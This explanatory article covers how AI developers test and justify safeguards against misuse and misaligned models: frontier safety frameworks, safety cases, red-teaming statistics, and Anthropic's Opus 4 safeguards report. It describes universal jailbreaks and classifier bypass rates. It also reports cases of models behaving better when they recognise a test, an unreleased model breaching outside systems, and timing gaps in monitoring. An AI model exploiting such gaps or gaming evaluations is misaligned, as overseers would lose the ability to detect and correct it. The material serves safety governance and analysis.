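# How AI developers show that their safeguards are sufficient, and what they promise when they cannot yet show it

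## What does it mean to say that an AI model's safeguards are sufficient?

The companies that build the most capable AI models say that they will not release a dangerous one unless its safeguards are good enough. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to decide whether it could release Claude Opus 4 under that rule. It was worried that the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be well short of that, but could not say the same of Opus 4. It explained in its report on the decision, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that Opus 4 did clearly better on some test tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some of the outside specialists who probed the model found it different in kind from anything they had tested before.

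Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier Claude model. It said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests went well. Some of the protections are classifiers, separate language models that read what users type and what Opus 4 writes back, and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems check for misuse that the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report ways to get past the classifiers. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

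All of these are safeguards, a term for any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Safeguards also include limits on who may use the model, and alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developer intends. Some companies call them "mitigations" or "countermeasures". Safeguards do not work every time, and Anthropic expected people to find new ways around its own. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called the residual risk. A developer that calls its safeguards sufficient is claiming that the residual risk is low enough for what it plans to do with the model.

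### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic made its decision under a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will then do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

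By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled within the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the evidence with advisers from some thirty countries. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

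Twelve is a generous count because METR found capability thresholds, which are central to the idea, in only nine of the documents. Those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on the quality of their risk management, and the best got only about a third of the possible marks. The documents also change often. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 2026, according to the version history in METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). With legal deadlines approaching in the United States and the EU, five of the largest developers published or updated fuller frameworks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute,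 2026) still faulted these for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

### The usual order of steps

Under most frameworks, developers follow roughly the same steps. They start with a threat model, which is a plausible route from the AI model to severe harm. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

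A threat model narrows down what the safeguards have to stop. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that making a weapon of this kind takes a lot of knowledge and skill, and that attempts often fail or get stuck at one or more steps. A model would therefore help mainly by giving advice over a long period, across many conversations. So Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's refusals and filters on many different questions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

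The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do rather than how well its safeguards work. For biology, this can mean long sets of expert questions, or trials that measure how much the model helps a novice. The tester has to draw out the model's best performance, because a weak attempt at a task looks much like an inability to do it. METR found a commitment to do this in seven of the twelve frameworks. A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them than in ordinary use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the following edition of the international survey.

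The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers word these thresholds differently, even for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was the ability to "significantly" help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's was "meaningful" help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft put help for low-skilled people in a higher tier of risk than help for medium-skilled people. None of these definitions contains a number, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show significant help. Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections unless it had established that a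 model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which is why Opus 4 got them.

The required safeguards depend on how dangerous the capability is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for a model at the "Critical" level, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For Opus 4, Anthropic had to make its protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", but its engineers could choose how to do so.

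A sufficiency test is a test or review used to decide whether the safeguards achieve that result for a stated use of the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The evidence usually goes into a safeguards report or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When the developer produces the evidence, judges it and publishes the conclusion, the claim of sufficiency is a self-report. There are still few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, as Bengio and colleagues note, and there is no standard external audit.

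The last step is to decide whether to proceed or halt. A conditional stop is a promise to halt training or release if a stated condition occurs, and not to resume until the developer has met another condition. Developers use it mainly for future models, whose safeguards nobody can test yet. METR found conditions for halting release in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both, and Cohere had neither. These counts are based on the frameworks as they stood in December 2025, and companies have since replaced some of them.

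### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that its model is unable to do the dangerous thing, as Anthropic did when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Or it can accept that the model may well be able to do it, and argue that the safeguards will prevent the harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on this second basis, although it conceded only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

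The argument from inability is the much simpler of the two. If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, it matters little who uses it or whether the filters fail. The argument therefore depends entirely on the capability evaluations. But the developer has to show that the model lacks the capability, which gets harder as the model approaches the threshold, because mixed results can be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic gave this as a reason it had not settled Opus 4's status by the time of release.

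Developers cannot rely on inability forever, because they are trying to make their models more capable. They also cannot easily improve only the useful capabilities because, as Anthropic has written, the capabilities that make a model promising for scientists are the same ones that malicious people could misuse. A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Bengio and colleagues think this shows promise, but the datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have removed everything, and the removal can make the model less useful.

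In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could no longer rely on the argument from inability for biology. Each added safeguards to new models because its own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had predicted that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". OpenAI later lost the same argument for cybersecurity. In August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

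The argument from safeguards is harder to make because it concerns a whole arrangement of filters, monitors, staff and customers, and it holds only while that arrangement stays in place. Attackers also adapt. Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time. That figure is for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs that make it ignore its restrictions, and it does not transfer directly to weapons filters. Still, it shows why developers use several safeguards in a row, which they call defence in depth. If each of two filters misses one dangerous request in ten, and they miss different ones at random, only one request in a hundred gets through both. If the same trick defeats both filters, one in ten still gets through. Researchers have built attacks that break each layer in turn, so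 a developer cannot simply multiply the failure rates.

### Sufficient against what, for what use, and at what risk

Anthropic's claim that Opus 4's safeguards were sufficient was narrow. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The security controls were designed mainly to stop capable thieves who do not work for a state. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights, it would have been a disaster, but it would not have disproved Anthropic's claim. Readers can't judge a company's claim that its safeguards are "sufficient" without knowing which attackers the company had in mind.

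Whether safeguards are sufficient depends just as much on how the model is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own employees and release to the public. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". During training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. After an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company began training its frontier models without live internet access. A model needs wider access once people use it for practical work, so safety then depends more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Safeguards that are sufficient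 for training in a sandbox may be inadequate for an assistant that can act on a customer's computer.

A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can no longer filter or monitor what people do with their copies, and users can retrain the model to undo its refusals. Some developers have tried to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data seems to be harder to undo. A developer that releases weights therefore has to rely mostly on arguing that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

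Judging whether safeguards are sufficient also requires deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a weapon, that each has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding alone and one in 100 with a model's full help, and that the safeguards keep nine of the ten from getting that help. Without the model, the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year. With the model and no safeguards, it is 0.1. With the safeguards, it is 0.019, so the model still adds 0.009 a year, or about one attack every 110 years. Better tests of the safeguards would make these figures more precise but would not show whether one extra attack every 110 years is acceptable. That depends on how many people an attack would kill and how much the model benefits everyone else.

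Whether safeguards are sufficient also depends on what the model's risk is compared with. Some companies define the risk they will accept as marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, an unprotected model adds very little risk if a rival's unprotected model already gives the same help, so each company can cite the others' models to justify its own. OpenAI guards against this by using a fixed baseline of 2021 tools, at least when it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

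Unlike risk managers in aviation and nuclear power, AI developers mostly do not use explicit numerical limits on risk. Bengio and colleagues found that the level of risk a developer tolerates is often implicit, so readers have to infer it from what the company does, such as delaying a release or restricting access. For now the developer sets that level itself, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate its decision before release. Definitions can also vary within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to match new laws in California and the EU, warns that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

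## How does a developer build the argument that its safeguards work?

Before a company can decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, it has to write down why its safeguards should work. Four of the largest developers have published rules for this document. OpenAI calls it a Safeguards Report, a term that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also uses. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a residual risk assessment, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (revised April 2026) calls for a preparedness report. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around documents it calls Risk Reports. The earlier version 2.2, which applied to Claude Opus 4, is still worth reading because it lists its criteria for safeguards one by one.

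### Assembling the file

A developer starts by listing the ways its model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI considers both malicious users, who get the model to help them, and misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend and could cause the harm themselves. It deals with theft of the weights separately. The list depends on how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework includes smaller incidents, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

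Nobody can test whether a list of attack routes is complete. Anthropic requires "a compelling case" that it has mapped the threats sufficiently, and Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated all of them. A missing route can weaken the argument more than a weak filter can, because testers mostly try the routes on the list.

Next, the developer assigns safeguards to each route. OpenAI does this by making claims, and at least one claim must cover each plausible known route. A robustness claim is that malicious users cannot get the help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. A usage-monitoring claim is that, although some help may get out, OpenAI will catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A trust-based access claim is that the people who can use the model would not misuse it.

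These claims need different evidence. Suppose a company offers a model with few filters to a small group of vaccine laboratories. The company would learn little about its risk by attacking the filters, because that risk depends on how well it checks who its customers are and whether they share their passwords.

For each safeguard, OpenAI then chooses a way to measure how well it works and a score that counts as good enough. It used to rerun the capability evaluations with the safeguards switched on, but the 2025 framework calls this approach "flawed" and drops it. The flaw is that capability evaluations use undisguised questions, so a model that refuses them all gets a very low score even if a simple trick would have made it answer.

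Testers have to look for ways around the safeguards, usually by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack them as a real adversary would. OpenAI proposes recording what the red team achieved with the resources it used. It also suggests counting the jailbreaks found in earlier releases and paying the public to find new ones. For monitoring systems, it suggests measuring recall, the share of dangerous conversations that the monitor catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Other tests measure how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices.

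The right test also depends on what the attacker can do. If people can reach a model only through the company's servers, Meta assumes an attacker who knows the best current jailbreaks. If people can download the weights, or retrain the model through a paid service, Meta assumes an attacker who will do so. Anthropic warned that its red-teaming criterion might be "difficult or impossible" to meet once untrusted users can retrain a model without supervision.

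Testing each safeguard separately is not enough. A classifier that flags 95% of dangerous conversations does little good if the staff who review the flags are two weeks behind, and a test of the classifier alone would not reveal the delay. For this reason, Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that it will find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough that the whole system does not meaningfully help an attacker.

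The developer uses the results to estimate the residual risk. None of the four policies gives a formula for this. Google says it may consider how well the safeguards work, how likely attackers are to get around them and what would happen if they did, how widely the model will be available, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other companies' models already offer. It says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

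The comparison with other companies' models brings marginal risk into the argument, which can lower the standard for safeguards. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment on stricter terms. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, conclude that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

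The file should also state its limitations. OpenAI's Safeguards Report has to include "any notable limitations" of the information in it. Meta's preparedness reports have to disclose known problems that could make the test results a poor guide to real use, such as changes in training that make the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI also promises, in its Frontier Governance Framework, to write down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk may no longer hold. This is useful because if a company writes "this assumes that customers cannot retrain the model", anyone who later proposes to sell retraining can see that the old argument no longer covers the product.

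### What counts as enough, and who decides

The finished file goes to the people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The policies differ in how precisely they identify these decision-makers and how much discretion they give them.

| Policy | What the developer has to show | Pass mark in the policy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None | The CEO or a person the CEO designates, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
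| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Safeguards withstand persistent misuse, and the weights are well protected against most thieves | None | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | The release increases the likelihood of harm by no more than an acceptable amount | None | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Safeguards bring the risk down to that of a "moderate or lower" model | Example scores on a few tests | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

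OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest what would change its mind. Its recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group cannot block anything. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who has the final word within the group. Leadership may decide without the group's participation, and the board can reverse a decision.

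Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether to approve the safeguards, and the officer also settled questions about what the policy meant. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback, but generally used it to improve its methods for the next time. It said it would "likely" ask before deciding only for "high-stakes issues". The safeguards needed fresh approval at least once a year.

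Google is the least specific about who approves its decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' policies, reports that an earlier version of Google's framework gave examples of the bodies that would approve its response when a model came near a threshold, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 names none, so an outsider can't tell from the policy whom to ask why Google accepted a particular risk.

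None of the first three policies contains a number that a safeguard has to reach. Anthropic's criterion is that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic explained that the number of failures this allows depends on the other safeguards, because a company that fixes jailbreaks within hours can tolerate more of them than one that takes months. This is a fair point about any single threshold, but unless the company has set its own threshold beforehand, the people deciding have to judge whether the results are good enough after they have seen them. OpenAI's method includes setting a threshold for each safeguard, but its framework does not say what the thresholds are.

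Meta does publish some numerical thresholds. One example uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers apply a typical range of known attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving harmful answers to 60% of the requests that use these attacks. Meta calls the figures illustrative, says it may raise them for riskier models, and requires strong additional evidence before it releases a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. Publishing the figures still lets outsiders question whether 40% is consistent with the "reliable refusal" that Meta asks for elsewhere in its policy.

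Meta also says that it will "demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's framework uses nearly the same phrase. Meta plans to do this by publishing its preparedness report in connection with the release, with enough evidence to justify its residual risk rating and, as far as possible, a reason for anything it redacts. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases and information about the safeguards on its more dangerous models, but it may summarise or redact this material. Neither company promises to let an outsider decide whether the demonstration succeeded.

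### Safety cases

Test results need an explanation of how they support the conclusion that a release is safe. A safety case is a way to give that explanation openly. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims.

Suppose a company wants to claim that its public chatbot does not significantly raise the chance that a novice will make a biological weapon. It splits this into smaller claims, such as that novices cannot steal the weights and that they cannot get serious help through the chatbot. Its evidence for the second claim is that 20 testers spent a total of 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that the testers were at least as skilled as the attackers will be, and that attackers will not spend more than 1,000 hours. With millions of users, the assumption about hours is very doubtful.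 A safety case requires the company to state this assumption, which an ordinary report might leave out, so critics can challenge it directly.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the safety case as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are "safe enough", meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. Companies have adopted the idea to different degrees. Google requires a safety case whenever a model reaches one of its main capability thresholds, and defines it as an "assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Meta plans to use safety cases for models that might escape human control. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. OpenAI's Safeguards Report contains much of the same material, but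 its framework does not require the company to set out the links between claims and evidence in this form.

Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) propose rethinking the foundations of safety cases as they have developed for frontier AI. They define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The AI companies' policies can be criticized on each part of that definition.

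An argument is defensible only if it can withstand criticism, so someone has to criticize it. Anthropic's policy told the writers of a Safeguards Report to make "an affirmative case for why we have satisfied" the criteria. People with that assignment will naturally collect evidence that supports their case. Red teams attack the safeguards, but none of the four policies requires anyone to write the case against release and present it to the decision-makers alongside the case for it.

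The phrase "in a given context" also raises a problem when safeguards are reused across releases. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new testing, because it can reuse what it built and tested for earlier ones. This is reasonable for an identity check, which works the same way with any model, but riskier for a monitor that reads a model's output, because a more capable model may express things in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. OpenAI does require a new review when a change in how it offers a model makes the existing report no longer reasonably applicable, but it decides for itself when that has happened.

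An engineer who writes a safety case for a valve can consult records of how thousands of similar valves failed. A company with a new AI model has only a few years of experience with earlier models, which were less capable and often had different safeguards. Its safety case may have the same structure as the engineer's, but with much weaker evidence. Organising the argument well at least helps readers see where the evidence is weak, but the format can also lead them to trust the argument more than the evidence justifies.

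### How much a clean test proves

Passing every test is weaker evidence that a safeguard works than one might think. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from any company.

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get a forbidden answer out of a filtered model, and none succeeds. If the filter's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, testers can rule out only failure rates that would have produced this result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

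With 3,000 clean attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, so if users made a million attempts, about 1,000 could succeed. The testers would need about three million clean attempts to lower the upper bound to one success in a million. If one of the original 3,000 attempts had succeeded, the upper bound would be about 0.16%.

This calculation is too favourable to the developer because it assumes that attackers draw their attempts at random from the same pool as the testers, whereas real attackers choose theirs. If one phrasing in 100,000 defeats the filter every time, testers who try 3,000 random phrasings have about a 3% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds it, perhaps by luck or by studying how the filter responds, will succeed on every later attempt and can post the phrasing online for others. The average failure rate across all phrasings is only 0.001%, well within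 the bound, but it is almost no help in predicting how often attackers will succeed.

The attempts may not be independent either. If 30 testers each try 100 variations on one idea, the company has 3,000 results but may have tested only 30 ideas. In the worst case, the variations on each idea all succeed or fail together, and the upper bound on the share of ideas that work is about 10%. Attackers also have more time than testers, because a test ends before release and people keep inventing jailbreaks for as long as the model is available.

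OpenAI's suggestion to measure success against resources deals with part of this, since this shows how hard a safeguard is to break rather than how often it breaks. But the arithmetic is similar. If a red team works for 2,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak, the rate of discovery could still be about three per 2,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 hobbyists who each spend ten hours on the problem would find about 15, and a single universal jailbreak is enough to defeat the safeguard.

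A filter that lets some harmful answers through can still be a good safeguard if a monitor watches what it blocks. One forbidden answer is not enough to make a weapon, and an attacker who needs help for months has to keep getting past the filter unnoticed. Suppose that each blocked attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts to find a jailbreak then has about one chance in 23,000 of keeping the same account throughout. The attacker can respond by opening new accounts, or by practising on another model that nobody is monitoring. OpenAI therefore lists a test of how many accounts a red team can create undetected, because the argument from monitoring is much weaker if accounts are easy to get.

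### Stolen weights and misaligned models

Despite these problems, developers can test misuse filters better than any other safeguard. Testers can make thousands of attempts to get past the filters with little effort, and live use produces more evidence every day. Developers have no comparable source of evidence about how well the model's weights are protected.

Thefts are rare and may go unnoticed, so a company that has detected none may be secure or may be bad at detecting them. It therefore has to argue mostly from the protections it has put in place. Anthropic's security criteria under version 2.2 included access controls, encryption, checks on suppliers' software, sample-based audits, and tests by outside experts with a record in competitions. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would take 5–10% of its staff. These are good signs, but most of them show effort, and only the experts'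 test attacks directly address how long a determined thief would need.

Developers also make the task manageable by leaving out the strongest thieves. Anthropic's standard excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, because further tests should show that the model would not meaningfully increase what they could already do. It also excluded sophisticated insiders. Google uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. Google recommends a strengthened version of level 2 for models that could greatly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its teams working on AI capabilities. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures. It may also accept a lower level of security if, for example, that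 level matches what other companies give to similar models. That would show that Google is no more careless than its competitors, but not that a thief would fail.

Computer security is an established profession with its own standards, auditors and penetration testers, but the evidence for alignment is the weakest. A developer that relies on alignment is claiming that its model will behave well in untested situations, including some where it could do great harm, yet the developer can only observe the model in situations it has tested. OpenAI's suggested evidence includes red-teaming in invented scenarios and a history of use with "no significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". A badly aligned model could have the same history if it rarely had a good opportunity to misbehave.

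Unlike a filter, a capable model may also work out that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Meta treats this as a possible cause of disaster in its own right, under the heading of losing the ability to evaluate a model before release. If it happens, more testing of the same kind doesn't help, because even three thousand trials without a failure would show only that the model behaves well when it recognises a test.

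Developers tend to test for the failures they already know about. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, describes a model trained to work on problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and when OpenAI's staff began using it, it failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. These should catch similar failures, but OpenAI could build them only after seeing what the old ones had missed.

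Meta's example scores show how modest present standards are. For models above a certain level of ability, Meta asks for at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. If the second score is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, as the upper limit suggests, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass. These scores alone would not support an argument for safety, and Meta says that they are provisional and that it will consider them together with other evidence.

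Because of this, developers try not to depend on alignment. They can instead assume that the model is hostile and argue that their safeguards would catch or stop it. Part of this argument can be tested. OpenAI suggests letting red-teamers train a malicious version of the model, or play one themselves, and measuring how much of the bad behaviour the monitors catch. It also proposes "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to break a simpler, weaker copy of the real security controls. If it fails, it probably cannot break the real controls either.

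The canary evaluation is another argument from inability, and it fails once the model can break the weaker controls. A model would need the same skill to get past its own containment as to break into well-defended computers, so the developer of a model like Astra needs stronger evidence that the containment works, even as that evidence becomes harder to get.

### Moving the argument from release to training

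Developers carry out most of the method described in the policies before a release. Google, for example, requires its assessment of deployment safeguards before external releases and high-risk internal uses, but not for further development. This makes sense if the danger comes from customers, who cannot use a model before its release, but less sense if the model itself can attack other computers during training.

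After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In the meantime, it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

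The monitoring that OpenAI described suggests what the evidence might consist of. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit in which a model produces text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning over the whole session. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

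A safety case could turn each of these features into a claim that the developer must support with evidence. The developer could test how often the detectors miss escape attempts planted by testers, and whether staff do pause the work when the 30 minutes are up. Up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, so the developer would also have to show that the model could not do serious damage in that time, which again depends on the containment.

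On 28 September 2026, OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases in its proposal *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A 2024 research paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, had already said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training as part of development.

A safety case for a training run is harder to make than one for a release because the finished model does not exist yet. At the start of the run, the developer can test the containment and the monitors, but it has to infer the finished model's behaviour from smaller or earlier models. Those inferences are weakest when training produces a new ability unexpectedly, which is also when the safeguards matter most. A developer can reduce this problem by making a case that covers training only up to a certain point and has to be renewed before the run continues. OpenAI's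 2025 framework already provides for assessing a model at a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. The safe interval between checkpoints depends on how quickly the model's abilities grow, which the developer also has to estimate in advance.

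## What have developers' own safeguard reports shown?

Safety cases for training are still only a proposal, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published arguments that their safeguards were sufficient for models they were releasing. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In all three cases, the company thought its model might help someone make a biological weapon. Both companies have since released more capable models than the two from 2025, but the 2025 arguments include detailed tests in which people tried to break the safeguards.

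### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy required the safeguards on Opus 4 to be robust to persistent misuse, and Anthropic had to decide what that meant before it could say whether they met the standard. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that it could not set a numerical target because nobody has solid statistics on how likely AI is to lead to an attack. Anthropic decided that the standard required it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, for instance as also covering unlikely routes, but rejected that reading as too burdensome for the benefit.

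Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online to be the most likely route. Such jailbreaks were common and easy to use when it adopted the standard, and it aimed to make them rare. It paid outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for each universal jailbreak they reported. At the top rate, a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour. Anthropic planned to check whether anyone else was paying more. It also hired firms to watch forums and black markets for other universal jailbreaks.

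The figure of 50 hours came from a public challenge. Participants tried to get past an earlier version of the classifiers to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and received feedback on how good their answers were. Of the 339 people who got the first answer, four got all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and none needed fewer than about 33. Real attackers have nobody to tell them which answers are correct, so their task may be harder, but they may also have far more than 50 hours.

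In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. The four successes in the public challenge were against a different version, so they do not contradict this result, but they show that good results for one version guarantee little about another.

Opus 4 used yet another set of classifiers. They covered biological weapons, whereas the public challenge was about chemical ones. They were also smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to get past. To connect the old results to the new classifiers, Anthropic replayed attacks that testers had used on an early version. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks blocked 93.1% of the replayed attacks, and the new one blocked 98.3%. The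 new classifiers also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that Anthropic had made by applying known tricks to 25 dangerous biology questions. These are good results, but they cover only attacks that people had already invented, and the 10,000 prompts amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests because they are variations on the same 25 questions.

People also attacked the new classifiers directly before the release and found several ways to bypass them. Anthropic reported that it had effective fixes for every bypass. It did not publish how many people took part or how long each discovery took, the figures that made the public challenge informative.

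Anthropic's argument depended on quick repairs. To test them, the company split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming by date and trained a classifier on AI-generated variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the new classifier blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Building it took less than an hour, although deploying one could take days.

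Anthropic also argued that a jailbroken model gives worse advice than a model with no safeguards. In the public challenge, graders scored each answer by how many useful details it contained. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 69% as high as the unprotected model's. Anthropic called the unprotected model's scores "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, at 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that participants had probably moved on as soon as an answer passed. The scores may therefore understate how good a jailbroken answer can be.

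Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a model is still useful for planning a biological attack after a jailbreak gets past its safeguards. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three groups of eight, and gave each person up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a working jailbreak. People using the model without safeguards wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups, while those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with internet search. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model over internet search. Anthropic tested only one jailbreak and warned against assuming that others would weaken the model as much.

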